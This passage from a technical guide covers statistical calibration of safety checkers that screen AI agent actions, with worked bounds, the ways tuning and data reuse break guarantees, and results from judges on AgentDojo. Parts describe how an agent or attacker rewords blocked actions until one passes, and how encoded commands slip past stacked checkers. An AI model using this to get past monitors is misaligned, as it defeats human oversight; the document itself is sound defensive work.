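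A simpler solution is to calibrate each group separately, using each action to calibrate every group it belongs to, and then apply the lowest threshold among a new action's groups. An unsafe action then gets through only if it scores below the thresholds of all its groups, so each group's bound still holds. The result can be over-cautious, and Luo and Zhou make the same criticism of a method for overlapping groups by Barber and colleagues.

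Harm categories raise a different problem. The checker knows which tool the agent is using, but only a reviewer can say whether an action was sabotage or a leak, so the software can't look up a threshold by harm category. There are three ways round this:

- **A shared threshold.** The lowest of the category thresholds works without knowing which category a new action belongs to.
- **A score for each category.** The developer calibrates the "leak" score on known leaks, the "sabotage" score on known sabotage and so on, and flags an action if any score reaches its threshold. A leak gets through only if its leak score is too low, so the bound for leaks holds. But the false alarms add up. If each of five scores flags 2% of safe actions, together they may flag 10%.
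- **A predicted category.** A classifier can guess the category, and the developer can calibrate by guess. The guarantee then covers "unsafe actions that the classifier labels as leaks", which may leave out the leaks that are hardest to recognise.

### Groups chosen after looking at the errors

The guarantee requires groups that don't depend on the calibration data. Suppose the developer notices that her five lowest-scoring unsafe actions are all unusually long commands, and she gives long commands their own group. The threshold for the other 94 actions is their fourth-lowest score, which is the ninth-lowest of the original 99. If length is unrelated to the score and few future actions are long, the average miss rate is now about 9%. If she searched enough features, she could nearly always find one that her lowest-scoring actions share.

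The weakness may also be real, so she shouldn't ignore it. She can define the group now and calibrate its threshold on fresh cases. She can also use training data or old incident reports to choose groups initially, as long as those cases stay out of the calibration set.

### Why no method can protect every individual input

Smaller groups allow more specific guarantees. The most specific would be that the checker passes any given unsafe action with probability at most 5%. No useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. Barber and colleagues credit this impossibility result to Vovk (2012) and to Lei and Wasserman (2014).

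The version in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues applies when no single input has a positive probability of occurring. Any method that meets the guarantee for every possible distribution must then include every label for every input with probability at least 1 − α. A checker with a 5% target must therefore flag each action, safe or unsafe, for at least 95% of calibration sets. The developer could do as well by ignoring the score and flagging 95% of actions at random. This holds even for easy data.

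This is because a calibration set contains no evidence about an input that it doesn't contain. Take any harmless action x, and imagine a second world that differs from the real one only in that, once in a million cases, the agent proposes exactly x and it is unsafe. In the second world, the promise requires the checker to flag x with probability at least 95%. But 99 calibration cases from that world would include this event with probability less than 1 in 10,000, and without it they would look just like cases from the real world. Since the calibration data almost never distinguish the two worlds, the method has to flag x at least 94.99% of the time in the real one too. Making the imagined event rarer brings this figure as close to 95% as we like, and the argument works for every harmless x.

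The result doesn't apply when there are only a few possible inputs, because each input can be a group with its own calibration cases. Assumptions about the distribution of scores can also help. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) mentions a method by Zhang and Candès that gives approximate guarantees if the scores follow a mixture distribution.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could at least protect every group above a certain size, say 10% of patients, without anyone naming the groups. They proved that a method can do essentially no better than applying a stricter bound to all patients together, which for a 5% target means 99.5% coverage instead of 95%. Because "every group" includes arbitrary collections of unrelated cases, a developer can do better by naming the groups she cares about.

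### Guarantees over a chosen family of groups or weightings

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, build on a method that they published in 2023 for this purpose. The user picks a family of functions f of the input, and the method makes the error rate correct under each of them. For a checker's misses among unsafe actions, the guarantee would be

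E[f(X) · (miss − α)] = 0 for every f in the family,

where "miss" is 1 if the checker passes the unsafe action and 0 otherwise. If f is 1 for Spanish-speaking customers and 0 for everyone else, this says that the miss rate among Spanish speakers is exactly α. The groups may overlap. A function can also give graded weights, and if it is never negative, the guarantee holds for a population in which each kind of input is more or less common in proportion to its weight.

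In place of a fixed number, the threshold becomes a formula such as t(x) = β₀ + β₁ · (Spanish) + β₂ · (free plan). For each new action, the software would do the following:

1. Add the action to the unsafe calibration actions, as if it were unsafe too.
2. Choose the β values that minimise a total penalty. With a 5% target, each action adds 0.05 times its distance from the threshold if it scores above, and 0.95 times the distance if it scores below.
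3. Flag the new action if its score is at or above its threshold.

The unequal penalties pull the threshold down until about one score in 20 lies below it. Because β₁ can move the threshold for Spanish speakers alone, about one in 20 of their scores also lies below their threshold. The new action was included in the fit and is exchangeable with the rest, so it has the same chance as they do of scoring below the threshold.

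The equality is exact only with random tie-breaking, and without it the method is slightly conservative. The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. A large family slows computation and makes the results more cautious.

### Language-model claims about obscure people

Cherian and colleagues tested the method on a filter that removes doubtful claims from a language model's answers. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo for short biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages, and used another model to split these into separate claims. A claim's score depended on how consistently GPT-3.5-Turbo repeated it when asked again, and the filter deleted claims below a threshold. They counted an error when more than three false claims remained in a biography. A language model judged which claims were false by comparing them with Wikipedia passages, so the labels are imperfect.

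The test used 200 random splits, each with 5,890 biographies for calibration and 2,500 for testing, and grouped people by how many views their pages received in January 2023. The error rate varied with popularity under a single threshold but was close to the target in every group under the conditional method. The filter achieved this by keeping more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones, whom the training data probably cover less well.

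The exact guarantee in this test didn't cover the popularity groups. The family consisted of cubic polynomials in the number of page views, so the method guaranteed the overall error rate and its average under any weighting in that family. Counting only biographies with fewer than 100 views is not such a weighting, so the accuracy within each group is an observed result. The smallest group made up only 1.5% of the data, or under 40 test biographies per split. The guarantee would have covered the groups if the family had included them.

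Guarantees like these can require removing most of an answer. On medical questions, guaranteeing with 90% probability that an answer had no unsupported claims left only 24% of the claims on average, or 39% after the researchers trained a better score. They therefore also offer a version that keeps at least 70% of the claims in most answers but lets the guaranteed probability vary by question, mostly between 50% and 85%.

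### Hard and easy medical images

Two other methods adapt the threshold to each input but give weaker guarantees. Both suit graded losses, such as the share of polyp pixels missed. Ordinary conformal risk control includes every pixel whose predicted probability is above one fixed cut-off, so it can find nearly all of one polyp and little of another.

In conformal risk adaptation (CRA), Luo and Zhou instead include the most probable pixels until their probabilities add up to a set share of the image's total predicted probability, and they calibrate that share. CCRA first corrects the model's probabilities on separate data. CCRA-S also sorts images into strata by total predicted probability, roughly the predicted size of the polyp, and calibrates each stratum separately. CRA and CCRA guarantee only the overall average miss rate, CCRA-S guarantees the average within each stratum, and none of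 them guarantees anything for a single image.

The experiment used 798 images and 100 random splits. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the share of polyp pixels found in each image and the target.

| Target miss rate | Ordinary | CRA | CCRA | CCRA-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.8 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| 10% | 15.7 | 14.3 | 11.3 | 10.1 |
| 20% | 26.4 | 24.3 | 15.8 | 13.8 |

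Most of the improvement comes from correcting the probabilities, and stratifying adds a little more. This measure counts both finding too much of a polyp and finding too little as errors, so it doesn't measure how much the worst misses improved. The printed formula for the stratum thresholds in CCRA-S multiplies the summed losses by n/(n + 1), but it should divide them by n + 1.

Resende, Graziadei and colleagues (2026), in *ReCIRC*, report results for the worst groups. Their method uses one set of labelled cases to estimate how each input's expected loss changes with the threshold. It can then convert a common "risk budget", such as 10%, into a different threshold for each input. Ordinary conformal risk control then chooses the budget on a separate calibration set. When the loss simply counts misses, this amounts to comparing each score with the scores of similar unsafe cases.

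The overall average loss is at most α, no matter how bad the estimates are. For a particular input, the expected loss is at most the calibrated budget plus the largest amount by which the estimated curve understates the true risk. The per-input protection is only approximate, because nobody knows the size of that error and the calibrated budget can be higher than α.

The experiments compared ReCIRC with ordinary conformal risk control and AA-CRC, a 2025 method that learns an input-dependent threshold from a chosen family. The target was 10%. The table shows the average loss in the worst group over 20 repetitions on the five real datasets, and its last column compares the size of ReCIRC's predictions with the ordinary method's.

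| Task | Ordinary | AA-CRC | ReCIRC | Change in prediction size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining polyps | 39.4% | 11.5% | 10.9% | +45% |
| Labelling news articles by topic | 17.2% | 14.1% | 11.4% | +207% |
| Recognising letters | 28.6% | 19.4% | 18.5% | −29% |
| Predicting medical insurance costs | 20.2% | 20.6% | 12.8% | −29% |
| Predicting superconductor temperatures | 14.6% | 13.7% | 13.3% | −12% |

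On the polyp images, the ordinary method missed 9.2% of polyp pixels overall, which met its target, but 39.4% in the worst group. ReCIRC's worst-group rate of 10.9% is close to the best possible result, because the highest of several noisy group averages will usually be above 10% even if every true rate is exactly 10%. Its lead over AA-CRC is small on three of the five tasks. The superconductor comparison is the weakest evidence, since Resende and colleagues chose those groups using the outcomes and label the analysis exploratory.

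The letter-recognition result shows how a budget can end up above the target. Every prediction had to include at least one letter, so easy images had error rates well below 10% whatever the budget. Calibration raised the budget until the overall average was near 10%, which left hard images with error rates above 10%.

The larger predictions for polyps and news topics correspond to more false alarms in a checker. ReCIRC also needs extra labelled cases to estimate the risk curves. The polyp experiment used 700 images for this and another 700 for calibration. A developer with a few hundred unsafe actions would do better to use them to set thresholds for a few named groups, each with its own guarantee.

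## How tuning and data reuse invalidate the bound

All these threshold rules assume that the developer fixes the checker, the target and the list of cases before the calibration scores can influence them. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues allows any score built from data outside the calibration set. In practice, the developer will want to try several prompts, read the misses and make adjustments. If she does this using the calibration cases, the formula still gives the same bound, but the bound may be false.

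### Why the choice matters

The rank argument holds only if a new unsafe action is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration actions. Suppose a developer has 20 checkers and deploys the one that scores her 99 unsafe calibration actions highest. Only those 99 actions influenced the choice, so that checker probably scores them higher than it will score new unsafe actions. The chance that a new unsafe action lands in the five lowest ranks is then more than 5 in 100. Liang, Zhu and Barber (2026) explain in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* that the selection treats the new case differently from the calibration cases, so they are no longer exchangeable under the selected model.

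A developer can check any decision by imagining a new unsafe action swapped with one of the unsafe calibration actions. If the swap could change the decision, the usual proof no longer applies. Choosing a checker on training data passes this test. So does choosing the checker that flags the fewest safe calibration actions at a fixed threshold of 0.5, because that choice doesn't use the unsafe actions. Choosing the checker with the fewest false alarms at its calibrated threshold fails, because that threshold depends on the scores of the unsafe calibration actions.

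### Twenty versions of one checker

Suppose a checker's true miss rate is a hair above the 5% limit. It catches all of 59 unsafe test cases, the minimum for a 5% limit at 95% confidence, with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.85%. Now suppose a team tries 20 such versions, each on its own 59 cases. The chance that at least one of them passes is

1 − (1 − 0.0485)²⁰ ≈ 63%.

If the team reports only the version that passed, its "95% confidence" means very little. Dividing δ by 20, the number of versions, restores the bound. Each version must then pass at a failure probability of 0.25%, which takes 117 cases without a miss, or 2,340 cases for all 20 versions.

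Testing every version on the same 117 cases saves most of that labelling. The division by 20 is the Bonferroni correction from Learn then Test, which remains valid when the versions share data. Without the correction, the chance of a mistake on shared cases depends on how much the versions overlap in the actions they miss. The table shows this chance for 59 shared cases.

| What the 20 versions miss | Chance that at least one passes |
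|---|---|
| All miss the same 5% of unsafe actions | 4.85% |
| All miss the same 4%, and each misses another 1% of its own | 9.0% |
| Their misses are unrelated | 63% |
| Each misses a different 5% | 66% |

Minor rewordings of one judge prompt probably resemble the first two rows, so the correction is stricter than necessary for them. But the team would have to know how much the prompts' misses overlap to use a weaker correction, and it can't learn much about that from 59 cases on which the winning prompt missed nothing.

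### How the bound gets lost in practice

Choosing among calibrated checkers also invalidates the guarantee on the average miss rate. Suppose 20 checkers have the same trade-off between misses and false alarms, and each has its threshold set at its fifth-lowest score on the same 99 unsafe actions. Each one alone has an average miss rate of 5%. If the developer deploys the one with the fewest false alarms, she is picking the one whose threshold came out highest by chance. Its average miss rate is about 9.8% if the checkers' scores on unsafe actions are unrelated. Real checkers tend to give low scores to the same unsafe actions, which makes the excess smaller.

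Training on the calibration misses is more tempting, because those are the errors a developer wants to fix. Suppose she copies the four missed actions into the judge's prompt as examples and recalibrates on the same 99 actions. In the worst case, the judge improves only on those four. They move to the top of the ranking, the old ninth-lowest score becomes the new fifth-lowest, and the average miss rate rises to 9%. Repeating the process raises it to 13%, but the calculation still gives 5% each time.

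Sarkar and Kuchibhotla (2023), in *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction*, warn that the usual guarantee fails when the target depends on the data, as it does if she relaxes α after seeing the false alarms. Announcing the looser target doesn't restore the guarantee. The problem most affects the claims she doesn't relax, because she keeps the stricter target when the threshold came out high, and a high threshold misses more unsafe cases. Suppose she keeps the 5% target when the false-alarm rate is tolerable and otherwise moves to 10%, which happens for half of all calibration sets. With 99 unsafe cases, the average miss rate is about 6.7% where she kept the 5% target and 8.4% where she relaxed it to 10%.

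When the lowest-scoring unsafe actions look odd, a reviewer may decide that they are ambiguous and remove them. Removing the three lowest of 99 leaves 96, and the rule now sets the threshold at the fourth-lowest remaining score, originally the seventh-lowest. If the three were truly unsafe, the average miss rate is 7%. Some low-scoring cases really are mislabelled, but re-examining only the cases that hurt the result introduces bias. A second review should therefore cover every case, or a random sample, with the scores hidden.

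Finally, a team can repeat the calibration until the checker passes. A checker just over the 5% limit passes a test of 59 cases about once in 21 attempts, so a team that keeps drawing fresh sets will eventually get a pass. Reshuffling one labelled pool with different random seeds and keeping the best split has a similar effect.

A reader of the final report can't detect any of this from the number of calibration misses, because the rank rule sets the threshold to leave about four misses whatever happened beforehand.

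| What the team did | What it may leave in the report |
|---|---|
| Chose among calibrated checkers | A "version 14" with no account of the other 13, or several checkers calibrated on the same unsafe cases with the winner's figure quoted as the bound |
| Trained on calibration misses | A checker or prompt newer than the first calibration scores, or prompt examples that match calibration cases |
| Relaxed α | An unusual target such as 7%, or one that differs from an earlier plan |
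| Dropped examples | A count of unsafe cases that shrinks from one table to the next, or exclusions listed without their scores |
| Repeated the calibration | Fewer cases than the team labelled, an unexplained random seed, or gaps in the dates |

A careful team could do all of these things without leaving a trace, so an auditor who needs certainty should ask for a log of every time anyone scored the calibration cases.

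### A fresh final split, or a correction for a fixed list

The simplest remedy is to tune freely on one part of the labelled data and calibrate once on the rest. *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves that the data used for tuning affect only how good the chosen candidate is, and that the final coverage is exact however poor the choice. The limit on how far the chosen candidate falls short of the best one grows with √log(2M/δ), where M is the number of candidates. At δ = 5%, going from 20 candidates to 200 raises that limit by only 16%.

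As in Pareto testing, the unsafe cases used for selection are no longer available for calibration. At a 5% target and δ = 5%, a developer who uses half of her 300 unsafe cases to choose the checker can allow it only 2 misses on the other 150, instead of 8 on all 300.

She could instead use all 300 cases for calibration and correct for choosing among a list of candidates fixed beforehand. With 20 checkers, she sets each one's threshold by the confidence rule at δ/20, which allows 5 misses in 300. All 20 limits then hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, so she can deploy whichever checker raises the fewest false alarms. This correction allows an observed miss rate of 1.7%, compared with 1.3% for the half-and-half split. It is at least as lenient as the split only up to 72 candidates.

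A correction covers only the candidates on the list. Farzaneh and Simeone allow any search method to produce that list, provided the search uses no calibration data. If the developer wrote the twentieth prompt after reading the calibration examples that the nineteenth missed, dividing δ by 20 doesn't make the bound valid, because the correction would also have to cover the many other prompts she could have written after seeing different misses.

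### Measured losses, and a repair without splitting

Liang and colleagues measured the effect on prediction intervals, where choosing the narrowest interval corresponds to choosing the checker with the fewest false alarms. In their simulations, each candidate model predicted a number from a random tenth of 300 features. They calibrated every candidate for a 10% miss rate, selected the one with the narrowest intervals and repeated this 5,000 times. They also ran 100 repetitions on a real dataset of protein structures. In the table, ModSel-CP is their own method, and extra width is relative to the best single model.

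| Data | Candidates | Calibration cases | Miss rate, uncorrected | Miss rate, ModSel-CP | Extra width, ModSel-CP | Extra width, fresh split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 2 | 100 | 10.1% | 9.3% | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| Simulated | 50 | 100 | 14.1% | 9.8% | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| Simulated | 800 | 100 | 17.2% | 10.1% | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| Simulated | 200 | 50 | 18.9% | 10.1% | 6.8% | 19.4% |
| Simulated | 200 | 600 | 10.2% | 9.9% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
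| Protein structures | 400 | 500 | 11.9% | 10.1% | 1.2% | 3.1% |

With 50 calibration cases and 200 candidates, the true miss rate was almost twice the target, but with 600 cases it was only slightly above the target. Each miss rate has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so the small departures from 10% in the corrected column are within sampling error.

The loss was also small in a ten-class classification test with 150 calibration cases and 14 to 38 candidates, where the uncorrected miss rate was 10.6% to 11.8%. The candidates were all random forests that differed only in their number of trees and one training setting, so they probably made most of the same mistakes. The same may be true of rewordings of one prompt. A developer who compares unrelated models using a few dozen unsafe cases is closer to the situation in the fourth row of the table.

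ModSel-CP restores the missing symmetry by including the new case in the selection. For each label that the new case might have, it adds the case to the calibration set with that label, selects the best model on all n + 1 cases and checks whether that model's prediction set contains the label. This sounds slow, but Liang and colleagues derive a shortcut. Applied to a checker's misses, with false alarms counted on a fixed set of safe actions, it works like this:

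1. Calibrate every checker on the unsafe cases. Let f be the lowest false-alarm rate that any of them achieves.
2. Keep each checker whose false-alarm rate would be f or lower if its threshold were one rank higher.
3. For each checker kept, find the lowest threshold at which its false-alarm rate is at most f.
4. Flag a new action if any of these checkers scores it at or above its threshold from step 3.

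The average miss rate is then at most α, and the developer doesn't have to set aside unsafe cases for a separate selection set. But she has to run every checker that survived step 2 on every action in deployment, which could be expensive if they are all language models. The checkers' false alarms also add up, and the guarantee covers only the average miss rate. The method didn't always beat the fresh split, which gave slightly smaller prediction sets in the classification test with 14 candidates.

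Liang and colleagues also tested a correction by Yang and Kuchibhotla that lowers α using a formula based on the number of models. With 100 cases and only two candidate models, it produced infinitely wide intervals. On the protein data, its intervals were usable but 41% wider than those of the best single model. *Localized conformal model selection* (2026) extends the symmetric approach to methods that adapt to each input.

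### Choosing a checker separately for each action

Some systems go further and pick, for each action, the checker that gives the most useful answer. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly this can fail. In terms of checkers, suppose 20 of them each miss a different 5% of unsafe actions, and the system always prefers an answer that lets the agent proceed. The system then allows every unsafe action, because one of the checkers always passes it, even though all 20 meet their 5% target.

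Their repair limits how strongly the choice can depend on the answers. The system picks a checker at random, and no checker's probability may be more than a chosen multiple of its starting probability. If each checker misses at most α on average, the system misses at most that multiple of α. With 20 equally likely checkers and a multiple of 2, the system chooses among the 10 with the most convenient answers. Keeping the total at 5% then requires a 2.5% target for each checker, which takes at least 39 unsafe cases. If the system can choose freely, the multiple is 20, so each checker needs a 0.25% target and at least 399 unsafe cases. The example in which everything gets through shows that no smaller correction is safe in general.

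### Choosing the target afterwards

A developer who expects to trade misses against false alarms can ask for limits that hold at many targets together. She gives up the least by naming the targets in advance. With 300 unsafe cases and δ = 5%, she could test miss-rate targets of 5% and 10%, each at a failure probability of 2.5%. The 5% threshold may then miss at most 7 cases and the 10% threshold at most 19, compared with 8 and 21 if she had committed to a single target. She can compare the false alarms at both thresholds before choosing one.

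For complete freedom, Sarkar and Kuchibhotla use a confidence band around the whole curve of scores. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true miss rate at every threshold is at most

observed miss rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n₁).

(They print ln(2/δ), but Massart's inequality, which they cite, supports the smaller ln(1/δ).) For 300 cases and δ = 5%, the band adds 7.1 percentage points, so a threshold with 8 misses has a limit of 9.7%. The exact calculation for a target fixed in advance gives a limit below 5%. The margin is the same as in the simple Hoeffding bound, so a 5% target again takes about 600 cases. The band covers only one checker, so choosing among several requires a further correction.

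They also mention choosing α on a third part of the data. As they describe it, the prediction sets compared on that part already depend on the calibration scores, so α appears to depend on those scores too. It is safer to choose α with one set of unsafe cases and the threshold with another.

### E-values

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*, allow α to be chosen afterwards without a band, by changing the guarantee. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. It therefore reaches 1/α with probability at most α. Suppose every action has a positive score S that is high when the action looks safe, the reverse of the checker's usual score. For a new action, they calculate

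E = S(new) / average of S over the calibration cases and the new one.

If the new action is unsafe and exchangeable with the unsafe calibration cases, E averages exactly 1. The checker passes the action only if E ≥ 1/α.

The resulting rule can be very strict. With 99 unsafe cases and α = 5%, a new action passes only if its S is at least a quarter of the sum of S over those 99 cases. If S can't exceed 1 and averages more than about 0.04 over the unsafe cases, no action passes. The method is practical only if S is close to zero for nearly all unsafe actions, or if some safe actions can have extremely high S.

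In return, the developer may choose α after seeing the calibration data and the new action, though not its true label. The guarantee is that the ratio

(chance of a miss, given the chosen α) / (chosen α)

averages at most 1. For a fixed α, this is the usual average guarantee. Otherwise it is weaker than it may sound. If she chooses 5% half the time and 10% the other half, the true miss rates could be 8% and 4%, because the ratios 1.6 and 0.4 average 1. A customer who receives a "5%" claim can't take it as a limit for that occasion. Ordinary calibration fails even this weaker requirement. In the earlier example of relaxing the target, the average ratio is about 1.09.

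Gauthier and colleagues tried the method on handwritten characters from 62 classes, with 2,000 calibration cases, and chose α so that each prediction set held at most three or five characters. Over 100 repetitions, the share of sets containing the true character was at least one minus the average α. With only 100 test cases, the experiment checks the code more than it tests the theory.

E-values also let a team keep testing until it has enough evidence. A running product of suitable e-values has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, like the gambler's money in the betting bound for graded losses. This follows from Ville's inequality, which Gauthier and colleagues use for batches of data that arrive over time. To test whether a fixed threshold misses fewer than 5% of independent unsafe cases, the team can start at 1, multiply by 0.99/0.95 for each unsafe case caught and by 0.01/0.05 for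 each one missed, and stop when the product reaches 20. The threshold passes after 73 cases if it misses none, or after 113 with one miss. A test with a fixed sample size needs 59 or 93, so the option to keep testing requires about a fifth to a quarter more cases.

### A protocol to fix before calibration

Suppose the developer has 300 unsafe actions and 20 candidate checkers, and wants a 5% limit with 95% confidence. Before anyone scores the actions, she writes down the following and gives a dated copy to someone outside the team.

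1. **The claim.** She fills in the population, the unit, the error rate, α and δ.
2. **The candidates.** She lists each checker's model version, prompt, score and preprocessing, and freezes them all. None of them may use a calibration case as a training or prompt example.
3. **The cases.** Reviewers who can't see the scores settle the labels and exclusions. The developer groups near-copies and fixes the random seed for any split.
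4. **The error budget.** She reserves half of δ for one later attempt. The 20 candidates share the other 2.5%, or 0.125% each, so each threshold is the fifth-lowest of the 300 unsafe scores.
5. **The choice.** She will deploy the candidate with the fewest false alarms on the safe calibration actions.
6. **The fallback.** If even that candidate raises too many false alarms, the software will ask the user to approve each action. A second attempt will need new unsafe cases and will use the reserved half of δ.
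7. **Access.** A colleague who didn't build the checkers keeps the calibration file, runs the scoring once and logs every use of the data. After that, the developer may study the misses and train on them, but she can't calibrate on those cases again.
8. **The record.** The final report will give the number of candidates, every exclusion with its score, and the results of any earlier attempt.

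## Extending the bound from one check to many actions

The protocol limits the share of unsafe actions that the developer's checker misses. A customer whose agent takes 1,000 actions a week will ask how many harmful ones to expect that week and how likely it is that none gets through.

### From one action to a thousand

Suppose an agent proposes m actions, a share π of them are unsafe on average, and the miss rate is at most α. The chance that an action is both unsafe and missed then averages at most πα, so

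expected misses ≤ m × π × α.

The chance of at least one miss can't exceed the expected number of misses, because the count is at least one whenever a miss occurs. Statisticians call this a union bound. If 1% of 1,000 actions are unsafe and the classifier misses at most 1% of the unsafe ones, we expect ten unsafe actions and at most 0.1 misses, so the chance of any miss is at most 10%.

This bound holds whether or not misses are independent. If they were independent, the chance of any miss would be 9.5%. If they always came in batches of ten, only 1% of weeks would have a miss, but ten harmful actions would get through in each of those weeks. At 10,000 actions the union bound reaches 100% and is useless, but the limit of one expected miss is still informative.

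The calculation does make other assumptions:

- The miss rate applies to the unsafe actions among these 1,000, pooled over the whole week.
- The 1% share of unsafe actions is correct while the checker is running. If it is really 3%, the bound is 30%.
- The limit on the miss rate holds. With an average guarantee, the 10% is an average over calibration sets. With a confidence guarantee at δ = 5%, the threshold itself may be bad, so the overall chance of a miss is at most 15%.

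The first assumption fails if the miss rate comes from a different population. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a theory of runtime safety for tool-using agents, reports how much the miss rate varied between two datasets for Llama Guard 3, Meta's content-safety classifier. It missed 15% of the violations in a curated set of 60 agent actions, and 46% of the attack instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material that an agent reads. The false-alarm rates were similar, at 9% and 10%. For ten unsafe actions, these miss rates give 1.5 and 4.6 expected misses. The second rate comes from only 35 short instructions without surrounding context, so it is imprecise (the 95% interval runs from about 29% to 63%) and may not apply to live tool calls. Even so, a team that relied on the first rate could underestimate its misses by a factor of three.

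The miss rate the developer measures also depends on how she samples her calibration cases. Suppose 100 tasks contain unsafe actions. Ninety of them contain one each, and the checker misses these 1% of the time. The other ten contain ten each, and the checker misses these 10% of the time. If she samples one unsafe action per task, she measures a miss rate of 1.9%. But the checker is expected to miss 10.9 of the 190 unsafe actions, or 5.7%. Sampling one case per group (here, a task) suits a claim about new groups, but to estimate the number of misses she needs to weight every unsafe action equally.

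### When the share of unsafe actions is unknown

Ray proves a bound that doesn't use π and holds even if every action in an episode is unsafe. An episode is a whole run of linked steps, such as a conversation or an agent's task. If an episode has at most H steps and the developer calibrates the miss rate to δ/H, the chance that the episode contains a miss is at most δ on average. Here δ is the target for the episode, not a failure probability.

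Extending the bound to many actions requires a very low miss rate for each one. For 20-step episodes and a 5% limit, the miss rate per action has to be 0.25%, which takes at least 399 unsafe calibration cases. For 1,000 actions and a 10% limit, it has to be 0.01%, which takes at least 9,999 cases, or 99 if only 1% of actions are known to be unsafe. In Ray's tests on AgentDojo, even a 5% target for a single step made all 23 judge models block everything, because each half of the data contained only 17 or 18 violations.

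CORA's budget for phone agents also applies to each action, so the 1% setting that Feng and colleagues describe allows up to a 20% chance of a harmful execution in a 20-step task.

Ordinary code can check some rules exactly, so there are no misses to accumulate over the run. Ray's examples are a daily cap on transfers to each recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access. A gate can enforce these by tracking the running total or the revocation. No such gate can enforce a rule such as "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation", because it would have to allow the payment before knowing whether the confirmation will come.

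### Why misses come together

The running example uses the same threshold, t = 0.26, for every action. If an unlucky calibration set put that threshold too high, it is too high for every later action and every customer.

Take the next 20 unsafe actions, and assume that they and the 99 calibration cases are independent draws without ties. The checker catches all 20 only if the five lowest of the 119 scores all belong to calibration cases. The chance of that is

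(95 × 96 × 97 × 98 × 99) / (115 × 116 × 117 × 118 × 119) ≈ 39%.

If each of the 20 actions had an independent 5% chance of being missed, the chance of missing none would be 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The shared threshold makes missing none slightly more likely. Since the expected number of misses is one in both cases, the shared threshold must also make many misses more likely.

| Misses among 20 unsafe actions | One shared threshold | Independent 5% chances |
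|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 35.8% |
| 3 or more | 9.2% | 7.5% |
| 4 or more | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| 5 or more | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 6 or more | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The difference grows with the number of actions, because more actions average out the random variation between individual cases but not the variation from the threshold they share. Among 1,000 later unsafe actions, the developer should expect 50 misses in both cases. If each action had an independent 5% chance of being missed, the chance of more than 80 misses would be less than 1 in 10,000. With the shared threshold, it is about 10%, because the true miss rate varies from one calibration set to another (it follows the Beta distribution described earlier). A company that insures many customers against the same checker's misses should use the 10% figure.

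A confidence guarantee limits this source of correlation, but not the correlation that arises when an agent repeats itself. If a coding agent tries the same unsafe upload in every task and the checker scores it below the threshold, the checker will miss it every time.

### Retries and feedback

Blocking an action can change what the agent does next. An attacker, or an agent trying to finish its task, may try again. With a 5% miss rate, at least one of 20 independent attempts gets through 64% of the time.

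Retries also increase the number of unsafe actions. Suppose logs recorded without a checker show ten unsafe actions in 1,000. At a 5% miss rate, the developer would predict 0.5 misses. With the checker on, the agent rewords each blocked action until one version passes, up to 20 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the agent makes an average of 12.8 attempts per unsafe action, or 128 for all ten, and an average of 6.4 get through. The formula for expected misses still works if the developer uses the count of 128, but the old logs don't contain that count.

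Real attempts are rarely independent. An exact repeat gets the same score from a deterministic checker, so 20 identical attempts succeed no more often than one. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do much better than 64%. To rule this out, the developer would need a stronger bound, which holds at every step k and for every possible history:

P(miss at step k, given that action k is unsafe and everything that happened before it) ≤ α.

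Under this condition, the chance of catching all of n unsafe attempts is at least (1 − α)ⁿ. The chance of missing at least one of 20 attempts would then be at most 64%, however cleverly the attacker chose them.

Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee this bound. Even when all unsafe actions are exchangeable, one miss is evidence that the threshold is too high. In the running example, it raises the chance of missing the next unsafe action from 5% to 6/101, or 5.9%. Retries are a more serious problem, because the calibration set may contain no actions that an agent proposed after a refusal. A bound that must hold for every possible history without further assumptions is also subject to the impossibility result for individual inputs.

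Ray uses two hypothetical systems to prove that logs recorded without a checker can't show how a system will behave once a checker blocks its actions. The two systems produce identical logs when nothing is blocked. When a checker blocks the first action, one system stops safely and the other may propose a new violation. Any method that uses only the logs and the checker's scores must give the same answer for both systems, so it will be wrong about at least one.

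The practical approach is to run the agent with the checker switched on. Ray did this on AgentDojo, using a small open model (Qwen2.5-7B) as the agent and two models from the same family as judges.

| Judge | Calls blocked | Successful attacks in 949 episodes | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 3B model, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |
| 7B model, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |

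The 3B judge prevented most of the attacks, but it blocked more than three-quarters of all calls. The 7B judge's reduction in successful attacks was not statistically significant. In a second run on 389 matched episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the 3B judge and 5 succeeded only with it. For the 7B judge, the numbers were 29 and 22.

Some of the 22 attacks that succeeded only with a judge may be due to chance, so they don't prove Ray's claim that blocking redirected the agent. Without a judge, 45 attacks succeeded in the first run and 38 in the second on the same 389 tasks, so some outcomes vary between runs by chance. Repeating the condition without a judge and matching the results episode by episode would show how many of the 22 are noise.

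### Two checkers in a row

Another way to reduce misses is to add a second checker and block an action if either one flags it. If each misses 5% of unsafe actions, multiplying the rates gives a combined miss rate of 0.25%. That is correct only if the second checker also misses 5% of the unsafe actions that the first one missed.

Suppose that two checkers each miss 5% of unsafe actions, and that 4% of unsafe actions are encoded commands neither checker can read. Each checker then misses about 1% of the rest. Even if those remaining misses are independent, 4.01% of unsafe actions get past both checkers, about 16 times the 0.25% obtained by multiplying the two miss rates.

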